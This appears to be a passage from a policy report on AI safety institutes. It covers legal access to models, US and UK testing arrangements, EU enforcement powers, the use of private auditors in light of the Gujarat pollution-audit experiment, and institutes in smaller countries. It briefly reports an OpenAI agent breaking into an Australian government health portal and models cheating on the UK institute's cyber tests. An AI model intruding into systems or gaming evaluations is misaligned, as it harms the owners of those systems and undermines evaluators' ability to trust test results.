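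A founding statute protects an institute from its own government more than from companies. Lutnick could rename the US center and rewrite its tasks in one statement because no act of Congress defined it. But this protection is limited, since the Office of Technology Assessment had a statute and still closed when Congress stopped funding it.

A right of access would help testing most, if the law were precise. A company could obey a vague law by supplying the public version of a model, with its filters on, the day before release. To run a test similar to its test of Mythos Preview, the UK institute would need a version with fewer safeguards, as well as enough time to run long attacks and read the transcripts.

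The duty to respond deserves more attention. A law could require an AI company to state in writing whether it had fixed a flaw that an institute found, much as the US transport secretary must respond to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. The company could still refuse to fix the flaw, but it could not ignore the finding.

A government could block models through a licensing system or an emergency power. Under licensing, every model has to pass tests before release, so a good result has to show that the model is safe, which current tests can't do. An emergency power lets a government stop one model after an alarming result. Current tests are better suited to this, because they are much better at providing evidence of danger than evidence of safety.

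### The UK institute's 17 days without access

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called his country's access to unreleased frontier models "really, really unique", according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. He said only the United States had the same access, but the UK institute lost some of its own within weeks.

Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee.

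On 24 September Politico reported the likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

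The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and it had some reason for caution. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that, the day before, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal in June. The UK institute had also let agents reach the open internet during a test in July. But the timing was very bad for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

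The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and Narayan confirmed it in a speech the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives had talked. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

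Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably began earlier, since Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. The problem also may not be over. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Could a British law have prevented it?

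Institutes probably do not need legal powers. The easiest law for Parliament to enforce would make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so such a law would not have applied to it.

Parliament could pass a broader law covering all models, including unreleased ones, from any developer with British customers or offices. That would have given Anthropic a legal reason to decline the White House's request. But the White House could have replaced the request with an order. It had already used export controls that year to keep Mythos and Fable from foreigners, and a British law cannot exempt an American company from American law. Under such an order, Anthropic would have had to pay a British fine or leave the British market.

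Britain could put more pressure on AI companies by banning untested models, but much of the harm would fall on British hospitals and businesses. They would lose access to tools that defend their networks, while attackers elsewhere kept using the same tools. The threat of a ban might still influence a company that wanted British sales, and it would be more credible if the EU and other large markets made it too.

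A right of access would be more useful when a company refuses for its own reasons and no foreign government is blocking access. It would also be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than against a company with only a sales office there.

In the September case, the decision was up to the American government, so an agreement between the two governments was a more promising remedy than a British statute. But an agreement would work only if both sides were willing to keep it. Transformer notes that the two institutes already had a memorandum of understanding on research and testing, and it did not prevent the interruption.

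### The June order

American policy is formally voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review of new models.

In the first stage of the review, agencies use a classified benchmark to measure a model's cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". In the second, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.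 The US center has no assigned role; the agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST, the center's parent body.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Even so, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates". This worry is reasonable after what happened to Mythos and Fable, because a company that declines a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department can restrict its exports.

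Outsiders have had trouble finding out how the review works. The administration had finished the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

In the White House Accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. They agreed only that making these steps law might make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Ten days later, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, a firmer position than Trump had taken before, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

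### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Congress has been considering the first of the four changes. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he had argued it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency. But his bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

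The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version dated 22 June, would put most of the center's present work into law. The center would make voluntary agreements to test models, assess foreign ones, and support NIST's work on standards. It would also check whether companies were adopting those standards and what obstacles they faced. It would have no power to regulate, and the bill contains no right of access or duty to respond.

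The bill would change the center's advisory role more. The White House would have to include the director in any meeting of agencies it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Either provision would have been useful when officials decided what to do about Mythos and Fable, although officials would not have had to follow the director's advice.

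The director could also publish evaluations, which might make it harder for White House officials to halt publication, as they did in June. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who might not want to publish over their objections. The center would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied.

Under the June text of the bill, the commerce secretary "may" study whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another agency in the department or to become an agency of its own. The secretary would then send Congress recommendations on its powers and funding. Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but it is optional. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety. Energy has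 supercomputers and experience of secret work, but a center in the War Department might find it hard to publish anything.

The center would also be temporary, because the section founding it would expire after five years. An institute with a known end date might struggle to keep the specialists that standards work needs, though it would be more secure than one a minister can reorganise at any time.

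The House science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, but then it stalled. In early August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed that vote as the latest action. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hoped to pass a wider AI bill, which would also put the center into law, before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

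Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass much stronger bills through the House, but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a Trump veto.

### British ministers' statements

British ministers have not ruled out legislation, but they have not committed to it. In August Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force companies to test models before release if it became the right way to protect the public. He said he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

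By October Narayan sounded firmer, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the speech that confirmed the return of access. The concrete plans were more modest. The government would consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that serious AI incidents and near misses are identified, reported and reviewed.

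Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident. Her criticism is fair, because a hospital can report that an agent broke into its network, but only the developer can explain what the agent was doing there.

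None of these plans would give the UK institute a right to test anything, and neither would Burnham's November offer of voluntary evaluation.

### The EU's enforcement powers

The EU has gone furthest in granting legal powers. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now demand information and evaluate a model itself, using the model's programming interface or source code. It can order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company that refuses access or breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

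The EU therefore has versions of all four legal changes, but not a licensing system. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the power to withdraw a model applies once it is on the European market. The Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

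Four months is too short to learn how companies behave under these powers. They might become more careful, or they might delay European releases and share less information than they would have volunteered without the powers. The EU's experience over the next few years should provide better evidence than any current argument.

### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing think companies are more candid when their answers can't be used against them. A developer that wants help with a weak safeguard may show it to a friendly tester, but would probably ask its lawyers first if the tester could impose fines. Obernolte's bill would protect this candour by forbidding any American government body to use information a company gave the center about an activity to regulate that activity. The ROOT CAUSE Act, another Republican bill, would create a board to investigate major cyber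 and AI incidents, and its findings couldn't be used to hold anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

Companies can be candid with an institute even if the law requires them to give it access. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, and manufacturers' engineers still help it to understand crashes. Candour depends more on whether the body that collects the evidence can also punish the company. An institute could have a legal right to test models while another body handles penalties.

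Voluntary arrangements are also faster to set up. The administration produced its review framework about two months after the June order, while Obernolte's bill was still waiting for a vote five months after it left committee. If models learn to evade a test, an institute can amend an agreement more easily than a legislature can amend a law. But the White House could withdraw British access just as quickly, and it could keep its own framework secret.

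The best argument for voluntary testing is that it gives institutes early access. Companies have let institutes examine models before release and with safeguards off, because they want to find flaws while they can still fix them. A law needs a clear trigger, and the most obvious one is release, which comes late. Companies might then provide only what the law required. A legislature could reduce this risk by treating the legal right to test as a minimum and leaving existing agreements in place, but it can't compel a developer's engineers to be helpful.

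### The case for compulsion

Voluntary agreements don't guarantee proper testing, even when every major developer signs one. By May 2026, all five major American developers had agreed to give the US center early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But a company that has signed can still hold back a particular model, hand it over too late for a proper test, or ignore the result. The company with the most worrying model has the strongest reason to do so, which leaves its more careful rivals to bear the burden of testing alone.

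In his October speech, Narayan used the history of Britain's mill inspectors to argue that laws need expert institutions behind them. Britain had passed laws to protect children in its mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors. The same history also supports the view that expert institutions need legal powers, because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while the UK institute needs the developer's permission to access a model.

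A law could also restrain the government. At present, American officials can pressure a company through export controls, purchasing and private requests, and the company may not know what would satisfy them. A law could define which models the government may test, for how long and for what purpose, and let companies appeal. Developers who dislike regulation might prefer that to a voluntary system whose rules change after White House meetings.

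Legal powers also have limits. An institute with too few testers gains little from a right of access, and no law can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The power to block releases would also put more pressure on the institute, because delaying a harmless model would cost the developer a great deal of money and the public would blame the institute for approving a dangerous one.

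### A separate regulator

A government could avoid much of this pressure by giving another body the power to block models and keeping the institute as its technical expert. Several American proposals take roughly this approach. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even one the developer uses only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. It was introduced in July, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

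The most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions of the bill were still in committee. The draft Great American AI Act would have the center itself license private auditors, a job close to regulation.

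A government could also rely on existing regulators. Obernolte has described the center's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular sectors. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in August that it was monitoring the hacking incidents involving AI agents. The office has legal powers that the UK institute lacks, but it would need the institute's help to work out why an agent behaved as it did.

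This division suits emergency powers especially well. The institute would report what a model could do, and an elected minister or a regulator would decide whether the danger justified stopping it. The institute could keep helping developers before release, and a company that disagreed with the decision would take its objection to the minister or regulator.

The division works only if the evidence reaches the regulator, and here Obernolte's two aims conflict. His bill would bar agencies from using the information a company gave the center to regulate that company, so regulators might lack the most useful evidence. The June text also doesn't make clear whether the center's own test results would count as the company's information. Congress could resolve this by protecting what engineers volunteer in conversation while letting regulators use the test results. Companies would probably become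 a little more guarded, but a regulator that could not see the results would have to repeat the tests or rely on the company's account.

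## Could private evaluators do the testing?

A government could also hand much of the testing to private firms. The institute would then write the requirements and check the firms' work, roughly as Marc Warner of Faculty proposed in 2024. It would mainly use audits and accreditation. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether a model or company meets stated requirements. Accreditation formally recognizes a testing or auditing body as competent.

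Some private evaluators already exist. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Faculty and Apollo Research as part of a British industry that employs about 12,500 people, and Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with the US center. Private firms can hire quickly and pay market salaries, which institutes find hard. But a developer usually chooses and pays its own evaluator, and an evaluator that reports bad news may lose the next contract.

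### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues, who estimated that a public body might need hundreds of staff, mainly asked which AI audits a government should do itself. They compared nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

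Every audit regime needs someone to develop the method, collect the evidence and judge it. Public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks for aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

To explain such differences, the study rated each industry low, medium or high on several factors, using a rough measure for each.

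| Factor | What it asks | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the risk | How well do people understand what could go wrong? | Length of international standards, and the share still in development |
| Severity of the risk | How badly could outsiders suffer? | Britain's National Risk Register |
| Cost of verification | How hard is it to check a company's claims? | How invasive the tests are |
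| Sensitivity of information | How much harm could a leak do? | The strictest secrecy rules that apply |
| Market concentration | Do a few companies dominate? | An index based on market shares |

The study calls the first four factors together "criticality". It also rated how rare the auditors' skills are and how much attention the public pays to the industry. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged about 2.7 across all the factors and aviation 2.4, while accounting and radio devices averaged 1.4. Governments did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. This makes sense, because mistakes do more harm in a dangerous industry, and a public body can manage audits of a few large companies but could not test every new radio device itself.

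From these cases Stein and colleagues derived three steps for deciding who should do an AI audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or claims are expensive to verify, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided they don't need sensitive information.
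3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

The study describes who does what in the nine regimes, but did not measure whether any of them works. It assumes that auditing goes well when the auditor suits the industry. Governments could all have made the same mistake. Aviation has some of the most public involvement, yet before the DC-10 crash near Paris, the Federal Aviation Administration had settled for an informal agreement on the plane's cargo door.

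The ratings are also rough. Radio devices got the top rating for sensitive information, although the main text describes that information as less sensitive. Advanced AI's average score ranged from 1.7 to 2.9, because nobody knows how dangerous it will become. The low end is close to the score for credit ratings, and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could therefore accept the method and still prefer private auditors.

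### Applying the steps to two AI audits

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Testers would need a version without safeguards and perhaps access to the model's internal workings. The possible harm is severe, the methods are unsettled, and a leaked result could show attackers what to try. Only a few companies build such models, so there would be few tests. By Stein and colleagues' reasoning, a public body should do this audit, and it could also use classified knowledge. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. The developer's staff could help collect evidence but probably should not help judge it.

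Suppose the government also wants to know whether the same company follows its own safety policy. An auditor would read documents and interview staff to find out who approves a release, whether the company has an emergency procedure, and whether anyone has used it. Stein and colleagues estimate that documenting a company's quality management would take one to three people between two and eight weeks. Auditors do similar work in many industries, and a leak would embarrass the company more than it would endanger the public. A private firm would do this routine governance audit, and the public body would accredit the firm and penalise bad work.

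However, a mistake in the governance audit could also be very harmful. If a company has no working emergency procedure and the auditor misses this, the company may be unable to stop a dangerous model. The two audits differ mainly in how hard and how secret the work is, and less in how much harm a mistake could do. Those differences are a good reason to use private firms for governance audits, but the potential harm is a reason to check them carefully.

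Private firms could run many automated benchmarks, since these need only ordinary access and fairly standard methods. They could also do most security audits, except those that would reveal how to steal a model.

The division of testing between public and private bodies can change over time. In aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and gradually let private auditors do more. But methods for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities still change every few months, so it seems too early to hand over those tests.

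### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors, though it comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years testing a different system with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report, but hardly anyone checked their work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

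The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
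- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just under the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

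The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. But auditors under the new system still reported too many plants as just under the limit for particulates.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Gujarat's government officially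 adopted the reforms in January 2015.

Because the changes were tested as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so the payments probably helped. Random assignment might have achieved much less without the repeat visits, since a plant could still have bribed the auditor it was assigned.

### How far the experiment carries over to AI

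The conflict of interest carries over to AI, and may be worse there because there are so few developers. A Gujarat auditor who offended one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator who offends one leading company may lose a large share of its potential income.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI testing. A pollution reading has a unit, a legal limit and an agreed method, so a second reading can expose a false one. But two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model if one gives it more time or better tools. Cutting an evaluator's pay over such a difference would be unfair, and might lead evaluators to all use the same safe, mediocre test. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and few firms can test for chemical or biological risks.

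AI tests are easier to check than factory emissions tests in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from week to week, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A second team could therefore test the same version as the first, with the same tools and limits, and find out whether the first team did the work properly.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down after a bad report. In the year before the experiment, almost 10% of them lost their water or electricity at least once. More honest audits reduced pollution because plants expected penalties. Neither the UK institute nor the US center can punish a developer, so honest audits of AI companies might produce better information without changing much else.

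Duflo and colleagues warn in their 2013 article that the findings may not apply to other industries. They are slightly more optimistic in a later summary, where they consider it reasonable to expect similar results from a version adapted to each market. The later view is plausible for governance audits, where a second auditor can confirm whether a required meeting took place, but the earlier caution is better founded for tests of dangerous capabilities.

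### Four current proposals

#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest to taking effect. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the signatories promise four layers of control in the one-page document. Companies monitor their models for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent external auditor assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from both.

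The White House gave the dates later, after a meeting on 3 December. It said that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the directors' committees aim to meet by then. Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against.

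These are governance audits, which assess a company's controls rather than what its models can do. Stein and colleagues would give that work to private firms under public oversight, but the Accord has very little public oversight, and each company hires its own auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, which quotes President Trump calling the commitments "morally binding". In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave his AI task force a role in enforcing them.

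That could still change. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force, said in October that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If officials do verify compliance, the US center would be an obvious body to help, but none of these announcements gives it that job.

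#### The draft Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo outside audits. Each would have to retain at least one "independent verification organization" licensed by the US center.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these verifiers would check that a developer follows its published safety framework and judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers would have to give them sufficient access, and the verifiers would send their reports to the center. The center could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

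The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the companies they check. The center would keep testing models itself. It would have $100 million a year for three years and could charge fees to verifiers and large developers.

This is much stronger than the Accord, but developers would still choose among the licensed verifiers. A verifier known to be lenient might attract more clients, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. The draft would also protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they audited. Few firms would take the work if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection removes a reason to be careful. The main check on verifiers would then be the center's threat to revoke their licences.

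Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their verifier's recommendations, although they could face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the Act's transparency rules. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House, or even to leave committee. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois already requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

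#### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would fund the system without choosing their own auditors.

This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, but Gujarat's plants had to take part. A company that expects a bad result could stay out of an opt-in scheme, unless customers, insurers or the law penalized it for doing so.

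The proposal also responds to political pressure on American agencies. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence and expertise, so Congress should have them oversee private auditors rather than do all the testing themselves. This would help if many auditors produced evidence that no single official could suppress. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and a president who could replace its head might also influence which auditor it assigns to each company.

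#### Accredited firms in Britain

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to support a British market for AI assurance services, which check whether AI systems are trustworthy. The institute would help write requirements for uses where the government needs a domestic evaluator, such as power or water systems. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) could then certify firms that meet them. Firms could use the institute's Inspect software and compete first for government contracts and later for private ones.

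The plan's proponents acknowledge that the institute would need a wider mandate. The plan would also give the institute an interest in the success of the firms it helps to judge. The British government estimated in 2025 that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and ministers who want that growth may not welcome strict requirements. Leaving certification to UKAS would reduce this conflict of interest.

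#### Who selects, pays and checks the auditor

| Scheme | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's board; no public body named |
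| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The US center |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse, through accreditation |
| British plan | Probably the customer | Probably the customer | UKAS, using requirements the institute helps write |

In general, only the clearinghouse would stop developers from both choosing and directly paying their auditors. The British plan would also do so when a government department buys the audit, and the department would want to know about faults before it relies on a system. The draft Act would legally require audits, which the clearinghouse proposal would not. A law that required audits and let a clearinghouse assign the auditors would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat than either proposal alone.

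Accreditation is also a weaker check than repeating an evaluator's tests. The auditors in Gujarat who reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit were all certified.

### Keeping the skill to judge testers

Repeating the work requires people who know how to do it, and an institute that stops testing may lose them. Officials who only read auditors' reports would gradually come to know less than the auditors and struggle to tell a careful test from a superficial one. The UK institute, for example, might never have learned that models cheated in its cyber tests if it had only read a contractor's summary.

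Evidence from the nine industries partly supports this worry. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies overseeing private auditors could rely more on generalists, who assess processes instead of products. In credit rating oversight, technical specialists made up at most 20% of the relevant staff, far below their share in aviation. But in accounting, where private firms do most of the audits, the share was as high as in aviation, so a supervisor can still keep a high share of specialists.

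Private auditors also may not share what they learn. The study cites the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information, and recommends that public bodies have a right to see auditors' evidence as well as companies' information. An AI company may object. If it redacted an evaluator's report, as Anthropic recently did, an institute without the full version could not judge the evaluator's work.

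Recruitment would suffer too, because fewer researchers would probably accept government pay to review other people's paperwork.

The best reply is that an institute can keep a small share of the testing. Gujarat's regulator made auditors much more honest by combining a 20% chance of a second visit with the other changes. The colleges that made those visits had experience from auditing the state's most polluting plants.

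American defence contracting offers a larger example. From 2018 to 2023, private accountants did 20% of the audits of costs that contractors charge to the government, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency did the rest, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO DCAA Built a Valuable Bench of Independent Public Accountants Now What* (2025). With the accountants' help, the agency met its obligations even as its workforce fell from 4,148 to 3,504. The law required the accountants to be competent and free of conflicts of interest. But checking costs is far more standardised than testing AI, and the agency kept most of the work.

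Which tests an AI institute keeps matters more than the exact percentage. Repeating a random sample of the benchmarks run by private evaluators would discourage careless auditing, but it would teach the institute's staff little about new dangers. They would learn more from the hardest tests, which need deep access and which, by Stein and colleagues' reasoning, the institute would keep anyway. An institute would therefore need to run those tests as well as the random checks.

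The center could repeat a sample of the private firms' tests and still have most of its staff time for other work. The illustrative center with 25 staff could complete about 62 evaluations a year. If private firms did that many routine evaluations, repeating a fifth of them would take the center about 216 person-weeks, leaving more than 900 for difficult tests, standards and advice. But the center would need access to the same version of the model that the private firm tested. Trahan's summary of the draft Act includes a right to sufficient access for licensed verifiers but no such right for the center, so private firms might be able to examine models that their supervisor could not.

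## Which functions suit countries without leading AI companies?

Developers have little reason to show most governments an unreleased model, so those governments have fewer choices than Britain and the United States. A company risks trouble with its own government if it refuses the US center, but at most some lost sales if it refuses a small country. Early access is insecure even for Britain, which lost some of it in 2026 when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models.

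An institute without early access can still download an open-weight model, or pay to use a closed one like any other customer. The customer's version has its filters on, so it is the right one for testing how a chatbot will respond to patients in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur. Testers in London and Washington are unlikely to test for this.

These countries need advice as much as Britain does. Their ministers have to decide, for example, whether a model may handle benefit claims or how to respond when an agent breaks into a government website. Australia faced such a breach on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent took information from a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

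Small budgets also limit what these institutes can do. Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. Canada budgeted CA$50 million over five years, and Singapore about S$10 million a year. Each of these annual budgets is roughly a tenth or less of the UK institute's £66 million.

### Six national choices

All six institutes in the table do some research or testing, and none is a regulator.

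| Country | Host body | Main function | Legal basis | One output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Developing and running tests | Government decision | Leadership of a joint test in ten languages |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Research | Government decision | A paper on what evaluators should disclose |
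| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research and evaluation | AI Basic Act | Experiments on model size and the safety of agents |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Research on local risks, through universities and companies | Government decision | Funding for tools that detect deepfakes |
| France | Several existing public bodies, coordinated from the centre of government | Evaluation and research | Government decision; no separate legal entity | A paper on priorities for evaluators with few resources |
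| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, and advice to regulators | Government decision; law on frontier AI planned | A report on risks from interacting agents |

Most of these governments built on organisations they already had. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022 and became the country's AI safety institute two years later. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found in 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, so reusing an existing body need not mean a slow start. But the think tank warned that bodies with a wider remit have to balance safety against promoting the use of AI.

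France and India spread the work more widely. The French institute, INESIA, links public bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency and a measurement laboratory, without merging them. India uses a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a small central office works with universities and companies on Indian data and languages. Spreading the work saves money, but a minister who needs urgent advice may have trouble finding out who is responsible for giving it.

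South Korea's institute has the firmest legal basis. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to run an AI safety institute, and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks and studying evaluation methods. The act also requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks and report to the ministry, so the institute has a regulator to advise.

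### Australia's institute

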